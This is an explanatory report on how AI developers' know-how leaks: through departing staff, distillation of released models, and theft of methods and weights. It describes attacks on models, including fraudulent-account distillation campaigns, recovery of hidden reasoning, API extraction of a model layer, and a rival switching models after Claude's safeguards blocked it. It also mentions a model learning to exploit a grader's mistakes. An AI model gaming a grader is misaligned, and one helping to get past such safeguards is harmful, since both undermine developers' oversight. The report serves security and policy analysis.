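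The earlier example was a private method that trains a model mostly on tasks it solves about half the time. An engineer who worked on this method is allowed to join a rival and use her skill at running such training, including her sense of when a run is going wrong. She is not allowed to copy the task library or the scheduling code. She is also not allowed to tell her new colleagues the method or its settings, even if she knows them by heart.

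Knowledge of what failed is harder to classify. A detailed record of 300 failed experiments can be a trade secret. But suppose a researcher joins a rival, her new team proposes an approach she has already seen fail, and she suggests starting with something else. She has saved the rival a month without revealing anything specific. Her sense of priorities helps the rival in the same way, and a court would struggle to tell it apart from good judgment.

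xAI ran into this difficulty when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. It accused OpenAI of poaching its engineers and encouraging them to bring confidential information. The final version of the complaint focused on a presentation that Xuechen Li, a senior xAI engineer, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI wanted secrets related to Grok 4 because it was behind in reinforcement learning.

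Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). She said employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, adds that Lin thought the complaint described at most the passive receipt of information, which isn't misappropriation under the federal act. In July, xAI gave notice of appeal, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs. xAI is also suing Li, who denies wrongdoing. OpenAI says Li never worked there.

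Lin ruled on xAI's allegations, and no trial has examined what Li said in his presentation, so the case is little evidence of whether anything leaked. But it suggests that a company can learn a good deal from job interviews without much legal risk.

Apple has gotten further with a suit that is partly about files. In July 2026 it accused OpenAI of extracting confidential information about product design, manufacturing and suppliers from former Apple employees. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple later accused at least 11 more former employees of keeping or using its information. In October, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*).

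The judge said that month that he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI denies the accusations and says that an employee who went back to Apple had sent over a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. By late October the judge had ordered OpenAI to hand over more details about its recruitment and its employees' devices (AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026)).

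The Apple case concerns hardware, so it isn't evidence of how often training methods leak. But it shows why files are easier to protect in court than ideas an employee remembers, since copying a file leaves traces on a device.

### Non-competes in California and Britain

A non-compete agreement is an employee's promise not to work for a competitor, or start one, for some time after leaving. The employer can enforce it without proving that anyone used a secret. California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, does not enforce such promises, so an engineer there can quit and immediately join a competitor. The state's Business and Professions Code, which Vanderbilt Law School quotes, voids contracts that restrain people "from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind."

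Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that California's ban on non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district outside Boston, by letting engineers carry unwritten know-how from one company to the next. Massachusetts enforced non-competes. California's ban dated from the 1870s, so nobody had designed it to help technology companies.

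The San Francisco Fed points out that companies in Silicon Valley dislike losing valued staff as much as companies elsewhere do. Each would prefer to keep its own people and hire everyone else's. The ban prevents this, but each company gets back from its competitors some of what it loses to them. However, the two regions differ in many ways besides the ban, and the political scientist AnnaLee Saxenian had attributed the same contrast to Silicon Valley's more open business culture.

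Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested whether people in Silicon Valley change jobs more often. They used monthly government survey data from 1994 to 2001 on college-educated men in the computer industry. About 2% changed employers in an average month, and living in Silicon Valley raised the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Rates were similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law matters. But Californians outside the computer industry moved no more often than people elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

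Postrel reports in *In Silicon Valley Job Hopping Contributes to Innovation* that Rebitzer thought job-hopping made sense only where the technology was uncertain enough to justify many experiments that would fail. That fairly describes AI research. But Rebitzer's study counted job moves and didn't measure what the movers knew.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than is reasonable. British employers can also require several months' notice and put departing employees on garden leave, paying them to stay away from work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind used non-competes of six months for some staff and a year for some senior researchers.

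The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index usually rises by about 7 points in six months. Some of the methods a researcher remembers will be out of date by the time they start a new job, though their judgment will last longer. DeepMind also has staff in California who don't have to wait, so a British non-compete does little to protect a secret that both offices know.

Trade-secret law could have a similar effect to a non-compete. Under a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, a court can bar someone from a new job because they couldn't do it without using their old employer's secrets. Gilson warned in 1999 that this threatened the advantages of California's rule. California courts have since rejected the doctrine.

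### How fast knowledge leaks and what it is worth

The best-known figures on how fast information leaks come from a 1985 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who collected data from 100 American companies. Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a company had decided to develop a new product or process, and they knew within about a year how a new one worked in detail. These figures cover every way information got out, not just through employees who left.

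If frontier developers' secrets took that long to leak, leaks could hardly explain why open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals would often have found the method, or a better one, themselves before they heard about it. AI secrets probably leak faster, because researchers change jobs often and models reach customers quickly, but Mansfield's data can't show how much faster.

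Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tried to measure what companies gain by hiring AI staff. They searched about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for people whose job titles or descriptions mentioned AI skills, and traced their moves into 3,502 public companies. For each company, they calculated how AI-intensive its recruits' previous employers were:

AI pool = sum over previous employers of (AI share of that employer's staff × that employer's share of the recruits)

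Suppose a bank hires three AI engineers from a company where 4% of the staff work on AI, and one from a company where 0.4% do. The bank's AI pool is the average of those percentages, weighted by the number of hires, which is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 0.4%, or 3.1%. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies with larger pools sold more than would be expected from their staff, capital and materials.

They did, but doubling the pool was associated with only about 0.35% more sales. The estimated effect was 0.5%, against 2–3% in earlier studies of information technology (IT) staff. Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe the spillovers from AI staff as two to three times larger, because they adjust for share of the workforce, which was about 0.2% for AI staff and 2% for IT staff. Dividing each effect by that share gives 2.5 for AI and between 1 and 1.5 for IT. Relative to their numbers, AI staff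 had roughly twice the effect of IT staff, but their total effect was only about a fifth as large.

A successful company may also find it easier to hire from AI-intensive employers, which would make hiring look more useful than it is. To address this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly states enforce non-competes, which affect hiring but not a company's quality. The results pointed in the same direction.

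The gains came mainly from recruits whose previous employers experimented a lot or were "flat", meaning they had few layers of management. Wang and colleagues think such companies produce generalists who carry more useful knowledge. But their "flat" companies may just be big ones, because they measured flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of management levels, and counted at most 12 levels. By this measure, a company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a startup with 50 employees and five levels scores 10.

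This is evidence that AI know-how moves with people, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI's secrets reach Anthropic. Neither company was publicly traded, so the study didn't measure gains at either one. Its data also end in 2023, and sales are a poor measure of how fast a company does research.

### Recent moves

In 2025 Meta reportedly offered leading AI researchers between $200 million and $500 million each. Such an offer could make financial sense. OpenAI's research computing budget was $5 billion in 2024, and a recruit who let a company skip 4% of a budget that size would save it $200 million in one year. However, the offers don't measure the value of secrets alone, because Meta was also paying for the researchers' future ideas.

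Meta hired Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and made him chief scientist of its new AI lab. The hiring campaign may have helped Meta's Muse Spark come within two months of Anthropic in April 2026, but Meta also had enormous computing power, and outsiders can't separate the effects of the two. Meta wasn't satisfied with hiring alone and also cut more than 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025.

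Other researchers leave to start competitors. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with several former colleagues. Two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI in January 2026. People who return like this can carry knowledge in both directions.

One developer can still learn more than another from these moves. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers, estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. If so, Anthropic probably learned more from OpenAI through hiring than OpenAI learned from Anthropic.

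Some researchers also leave American developers for Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent later that year. Such a recruit could be worth more to a Chinese developer than to an American one, because American developers have many other chances to pick up the same know-how. An American employer would find it harder to enforce a court order in China.

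But Chinese developers don't seem to depend on returning staff. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. Researchers who return to China also lose touch with former colleagues more easily than those who move across San Francisco, so their knowledge goes out of date sooner.

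Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation. Unlike Californian developers, Chinese developers can therefore delay their employees' moves to domestic competitors.

### Conversations and shared suppliers

People can pass on knowledge without changing jobs. In the 1980s the economist Eric von Hippel found that engineers at competing American steel mills regularly helped one another with technical problems. Engineers who gave useful advice could expect some in return, and they usually held back whatever was most valuable to their company. AI researchers who used to work together have similar reasons to trade hints. This channel is the hardest to measure because such conversations leave almost no record.

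Suppliers can carry knowledge too. Gilson noted that companies acquire know-how through contracts with suppliers as well as through informal contact. Several AI developers may buy worked examples and practice environments from the same firm, which learns something from each order. Suppose a developer asks for 5,000 tasks in which an agent has to repair a company's accounts, and wants its current model to fail about half of them. The supplier then knows what the developer is training for and roughly how good its model is. A contract can forbid the supplier to resell the tasks, but it can't easily stop the supplier's staff from using what they learned to make better tasks for the next customer.

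Developers evidently worry about leaks to competitors. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several of Meta's competitors. Google, reportedly Scale's largest customer, planned to stop using Scale, and OpenAI also wound down its work with the company.

### If AI agents do most of the research

Agents don't change employers or socialize with former colleagues. If agents do most of the research, fewer people will know the details, but each of those people may supervise much more of the work.

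Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them join a rival each year, and each knows a random 2% of the developer's current secrets. The chance that none of the 50 knows a particular secret is 0.98^50, or 36%. So between them, the 50 know 64% of the secrets on average. The table shows what happens if the developer cuts its research staff to 100 and people leave at the same rate.

| Researchers | Number who join the rival each year | Share of secrets each one knows | Share of secrets known to at least one of them |
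|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 2% | 64% |
| 100 | 5 | 2% | 10% |
| 100 | 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 100 | 5 | 20% | 67% |

These numbers are invented, and people who know a secret may keep it. But with a tenth of the staff, the potential leak stays about the same size only if each person knows about ten times as much. That could happen, because someone who directs hundreds of agents sees the results of many projects and can ask an internal model to summarize the rest.

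Supervisors who rely on an internal model may carry less detail, but their new employer may not need it. If a recruit says only that a certain kind of training works, the new employer's agents can try many versions of it. Such a hint would help another leading American developer more than a Chinese one with weaker models and fewer chips.

A small staff is also easier to keep. A developer could pay each person far more if it had 100 staff rather than 1,000, and it would notice sooner if one of them seemed likely to leave.

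A developer could measure which effect is stronger. It could ask a researcher to write down from memory everything they know about a recent method, then give the notes to a team that had never worked on it. A second team would get the same agents and chips but no notes. The difference in how long the teams took to reproduce the method would show how much one person can carry. If the developer repeated the test each year and counted how many people left, it could see whether the total knowledge leaving with them was rising or falling.

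Outsiders could check whether rivals match a new capability sooner when they have hired someone who worked on it. That evidence would be weaker, because companies tend to hire people for projects they have already decided to pursue.

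## What can a rival extract from a released model?

A rival can distill a released model with only customer access, without hiring anyone from its developer or learning how the staff built it.

"Distillation" used to mean something narrower. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, developers train a small "student" model to match all the probabilities of a larger "teacher" model. Training reduces this quantity:

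loss = −Σ (teacher's probability for a word × logarithm of the student's probability for that word)

In distillation, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A paying customer usually sees only the word the teacher picked, so the student has to learn from that. But the teacher picks likely words more often, so over enough examples the student still moves toward the same probabilities. Hiding the probabilities therefore slows distillation but doesn't prevent it. Most people now use "distillation" for this looser practice of training on the teacher's outputs, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" would describe it better.

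### From prompts to a better model

Suppose a rival wants its model to get better at repairing software. It would go through four steps:

1. **Choose prompts.** The rival collects 20,000 broken programs, each with an automatic test of whether a repair works.
2. **Collect transcripts.** It gives each program to the stronger model four times and saves everything the model does, including the files it opens, the commands it runs and the final repair.
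3. **Filter.** It runs the tests, throws out the failed repairs and removes near-duplicates. Perhaps 50,000 of the 80,000 transcripts remain.
4. **Train.** Its own model learns to predict each step the stronger model took, given everything that came before.

The rival needs some skill to choose the prompts. Its model learns little from programs it can already repair, and if the selection is narrow, the model may learn to repair only those kinds of programs. The rival also needs a lot of access. If each attempt takes 50 steps and the seller counts every step as an exchange, 80,000 attempts come to four million exchanges.

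### Answers, reasoning, grades and internals

Final answers are the easiest thing to collect, but they can be uninformative, since the answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number. The reasoning behind it shows which approach the model tried, where it noticed a mistake and how it checked the result, so a student model can learn much more from it. *Adversarial Distillation*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, therefore treats the copying of reasoning as one of the most urgent concerns. Developers usually hide the raw reasoning, but this doesn't always work. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reported in August 2026 that eight researchers had found a way to recover hidden reasoning from leading models through their public interfaces.

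A rival can also use the strong model to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Because the rival's model is then practicing instead of copying, it may find approaches the stronger model wouldn't have used. Grading is most useful for work that no automatic test can check, such as writing a clear report. But the rival's model may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, which was one of DeepSeek's reasons for giving up on grading each reasoning step when it trained R1.

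It is much harder to learn about the model's internals. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, managed it for one layer. A language model's last step turns a list of internal numbers, h, into a score for every word in its vocabulary:

scores = W × h

W is a fixed table of weights. The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries while h has only a few thousand numbers, so the scores can vary in only a few thousand independent ways. Carlini and colleagues worked out the length of h and most of W from how the scores varied across many answers. For two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, this cost less than $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted what their interfaces revealed. The technique exposed the models' width and one layer of weights, but not the other layers, the training data or the training method.

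### Anthropic's disclosure

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for about 80% of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gave much larger numbers and accused more companies, including SenseTime, for which it gave no count.

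| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
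| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count | |

The totals are misleading because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's count averages more than 860,000 exchanges a day, over three times Moonshot's average if Moonshot was active for all three months.

The developers also wanted different things from Claude. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had it grade answers against a list of criteria and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Moonshot concentrated on coding, tool use and agents that operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax wanted coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently had its prompts and software ready, so Anthropic had about a day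 after the release before the copying began. MiniMax would still have needed weeks or months to train on what it collected.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a rival learned. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February count are about an eighth of the 1.2 million prompts in OpenThoughts 3, a public collection of reasoning examples. They might noticeably improve one skill but could hardly account for a whole model. The later counts are large enough to matter much more, but they include exchanges that served purposes other than training. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies as if they came from Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of these for training.

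### Replies and doubts

The three companies named in February did not immediately respond to Reuters (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). After American officials later accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected the claim and argued that distillation is common in both countries (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In September the ministry called a new set of American accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

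Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal technique, and distills its own models to make cheaper ones. It objects to the use of false accounts and violations of terms of service. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, thinks the phrase "distillation attacks" blurs the difference between this misconduct and ordinary distillation. *The Distillation Panic* (Lambert, 2026) argues that the confusion was already influencing bills in Congress and an executive order, and that these measures could hurt American companies that build on Chinese models.

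Other critics saw the disclosure as lobbying. Anthropic has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China, and it used its findings to argue for them. It argued that fast progress in China makes the restrictions look useless, when much of that progress comes from American models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes a skeptical reception, with commentators pointing out that Anthropic had faced accusations over its own data collection, including a case about scraping Reddit. In September 2025, the company had also reached a $1.5 billion settlement with authors who sued over books it allegedly used for training.

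Anthropic has an interest in export controls and published no measurement to support its claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, so there is good reason to doubt that claim. Its interest is a weaker reason to doubt that the campaigns happened. Anthropic says it matched account data to particular companies and in some cases to senior staff. Outsiders can't check this, but Just Security points out that OpenAI described similar activity by DeepSeek employees in a disclosure to Congress, though OpenAI also has commercial reasons to complain about Chinese competitors.

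The US government went further than Anthropic. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese developers and called distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement." The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but neither shows how much the resulting models improved. Some of the details are also hard to believe. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1 came out.

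### What Chinese documents show

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In a paper from February 2026, researchers including staff of the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several agents should share a programming job.

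A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers with few chips because they can pay for an expensive answer once and train on it repeatedly. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though they don't tell companies to distill American models.

The review is good evidence that distillation is common in China, and it doesn't rely on an American competitor's claims. It is weaker evidence about the frontier. The teachers in these examples were often old (GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper appeared), and many of the students were small models for particular jobs. A company secretly copying the newest Claude would also be unlikely to publish a paper about it.

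### How much ability carries over?

Early experiments were discouraging for rivals. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought these models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests found almost no improvement on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but not what it knew.

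By 2025 distillation worked much better, at least for reasoning. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 1,000 difficult questions and reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The model's score on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 27% to 50%. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the model had probably already learned most of the mathematics it needed. The examples seem to have taught it to work through a problem at length. DeepSeek also improved a model of this size much more by training it on R1's answers than by using reinforcement learning.

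These results are consistent with the 2023 ones because the newer students were stronger to begin with and copied reasoning instead of short replies. The student's earlier training still limits what it can gain, since a model that has never learned the relevant mathematics won't learn it from a thousand worked solutions. Distillation therefore helps an established developer such as Moonshot more than a newcomer.

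Anthropic says its experiments in 2026 found "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected. It also says that distilled reasoning could improve a model's abilities in biology and hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. If so, distillation now improves abilities well beyond the tasks it covers, which it didn't do in 2023. But Anthropic gave no scores, so others can't tell how large the effects were.

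No one knows how much of China's overall progress comes from distillation, either. A US official told Reuters that the government considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

The timing gives some support to the second view. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by a Washington think tank, estimates that the American lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The three American agencies date the organized campaigns from "at least late 2024," so most of the catching up came before the copying they describe. But earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, and the lead might have grown more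 without distillation. SCSP also warns that benchmark scores can't be used to separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

### Distillation among American companies

Almost all the published accusations are against Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, and either could sue an American rival much more easily than a Chinese one. They would also gain less from copying each other, because their best models are about equally strong. OpenAI might still want to copy Claude's skill at software engineering, but that wouldn't make its model better overall.

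A smaller American developer has more to gain, and it can lawfully train on the outputs of a Chinese open-weight model. Thinking Machines Lab did this with its Inkling model, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital. It trained the base model independently, then used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start teaching it to follow instructions. If Moonshot had copied some of Kimi's skill from Claude, a little of Anthropic's work may have reached an American competitor by way of China.

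Open-weight teachers also make bans on distillation less effective. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that the best ones are now strong enough for developers to do without Claude or GPT. They may also be easier to learn from, because developers can modify them. However, a student that learns only from open-weight models will have trouble learning skills that only closed models have.

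### The crackdown of late 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distill. Anthropic looks for patterns across many accounts, shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, and can ask suspicious customers to verify their identity. The three American agencies also recommended subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training. This could work, but a company that suspected the wrong customer would be selling worse answers without telling the customer.

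Defenses at one company can push distillers toward another. Anthropic says that Zhipu AI tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American company. In late November, Reuters reported that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* describes a wider shift to Gemini. Google responded by banning suspicious accounts (Faisal 2026, *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*).

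Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that enforcement can do much to stop distillation. Students, programmers and professors in China, as well as AI developers, pay resellers for access to American models, so the market would survive even if every AI developer stopped paying. Some resellers also record their customers' conversations with the models and sell the records to AI developers. The US government briefly restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Uren thinks these restrictions would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only by stopping nearly everyone from using the models.

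The crackdown seems to have slowed some Chinese developers. Zhipu AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date. A person familiar with the matter attributed part of the delay to better safeguards against distillation (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too.

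It is hard to tell how much of these delays came from followers losing their best teacher models, because they lost chips at almost the same time. Chinese developers had been renting American chips in data centers abroad, and such chips were reportedly crucial to building Kimi K3. Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, anyone supplying American chips to a foreign data center needs a license if the center gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026)).

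The chip rule probably doesn't explain why GLM-5.5 missed November, since the rule took effect only 11 days before the end of the month. Training could easily have run late anyway, because GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the existing model on which Zhipu AI based its stopgap release, GLM-5.4. The source did blame the chip rule for a possible further delay into 2027.

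Moonshot's case provides even less evidence about distillation. The company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its foreign computing power entirely. That forecast is about chips, and the company hasn't lost all its foreign computing power. It is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It can also still learn from Google's and Meta's models, so we can't tell from its delays what would happen without distillation.

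Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be only a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent companies most because large ones such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. Longer delays at Moonshot than at ByteDance would fit that prediction, but a chip shortage could also explain them if ByteDance has more chips. The next models' test scores might better separate the two explanations. The companies that distilled mostly wanted coding, tool use and reasoning, so losing access to distillation should hurt those skills most, while a chip shortage should hurt a model's skills more evenly.

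### What the answers leave out

A model's answers show what it can do but reveal little about how its developer trained it. In the earlier example, a developer halves its training costs by choosing tasks its model solves about half the time. A rival could collect 100 million answers from the finished model without finding any sign of that method.

Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI has reported attempts by Chinese developers to recreate its whole training pipeline. A rival can get quite far with this, because a strong model can write the practice tasks, solve them, filter the solutions and grade the student model. But the resulting pipeline is the rival's own design and depends on someone else's model, so the rival has to wait for the next release to reach the next level of capability this way. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves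 warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Besides copying the model's skills, a rival can also ask the model for help with research.

Outsiders can't collect answers from an unreleased model. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. It might have missed some, but a rival would first have needed an approved customer's access or a way into Anthropic's own systems.

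Keeping a model internal therefore delays distillation by the same amount of time. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for four months before selling it, and a rival needs three months to collect answers and train on them. Even if the rival starts on release day, it gets the new skills seven months after the developer did. If the developer sells only a smaller model distilled from the internal one, the rival will be training on the smaller model's answers and may never see the internal model's best work.

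## How well can a developer guard its methods and weights?

Unlike distillers, who copy the answers a developer sells, thieves target what it keeps private, including its models' weights and training methods.

### A file and an idea

A developer can keep its weights off laptops because the file is very large and only the servers that train or run the model need it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think developers probably can't do the same for methods, because researchers have to discuss a method to use it, and they do so in offices, at home and at conferences. A glimpse of a whiteboard could reveal a training trick but would reveal nothing useful about the weights.

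In a RAND study, 20 specialists rated the ways a thief could get at a developer's methods. They worried most about people, including employees who say too much in casual conversation. They also thought that even an amateur could exploit basic failures such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Most were security experts and only one was an AI researcher, so they probably knew more about how a method could be stolen than about how it could be used.

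Stolen weights give a rival the current model at once, even if the developer hasn't released it, and the developer can't cut off access by banning an account. But the stolen model falls behind as the developer builds better ones. A rival 8 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index that stole the leader's best model would catch up that day. If it then made no further progress while the leader kept gaining 14 points a year, it would be 8 points behind again in about seven months. A rival with enough chips would do better by using the stolen model for research.

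A stolen method can improve every model a rival trains afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods increase effective computing power roughly threefold each year on average. A rival that obtained a full year's improvements could train as if it had three times as many chips. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner guessed that American export controls had raised Chinese developers' computing costs by about the same factor, so one year of stolen methods might offset the controls.

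That is probably too high for a theft from one company. The threefold figure covers the whole field from 2012 to 2023, when developers published much of what they found. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues didn't try to value any particular theft.

An American developer would struggle to use a competitor's stolen weights, because it would have to hide a whole model from its own staff and the courts. A stolen idea would be much easier to hide. A Chinese developer has less to fear from American courts, so the theft of weights is mainly a worry between developers in different countries.

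### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for methods, each designed to stop a stronger attacker. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's rough resources | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Ordinary company security |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
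| 3 | Criminal group or disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, logged access, checks on staff |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment, travel rules |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work |

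The main idea is to divide the secrets into compartments, so that one bribed employee or stolen password exposes only some of them. The first two levels cost little. The third resembles what defense contractors already do. The fourth and fifth would change how the whole company works and might require help from the government. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that the fifth level could plausibly stop most top-priority operations.

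An in-house coding assistant that can search all of the company's code could undermine the compartments by showing an engineer a method from one she isn't allowed to enter. The developer could give each compartment its own assistant, but an assistant with access to less of the company's work would probably be less useful for research. If agents do most of the research, however, more of the methods could stay on guarded servers and employees might know fewer of them, which would make guarding methods more like guarding weights.

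### Thefts and accidents

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage convictions were later overturned, but the theft convictions stand. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he took thousands of pages of confidential information about AI. The pages included hardware blueprints and details of the software Google uses to train language models in its data centers, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. He wanted to build a startup in China, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

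Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that federal judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage part of the verdict on August 20. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as seeing "no indication at trial" that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

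The seven theft convictions still stand. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

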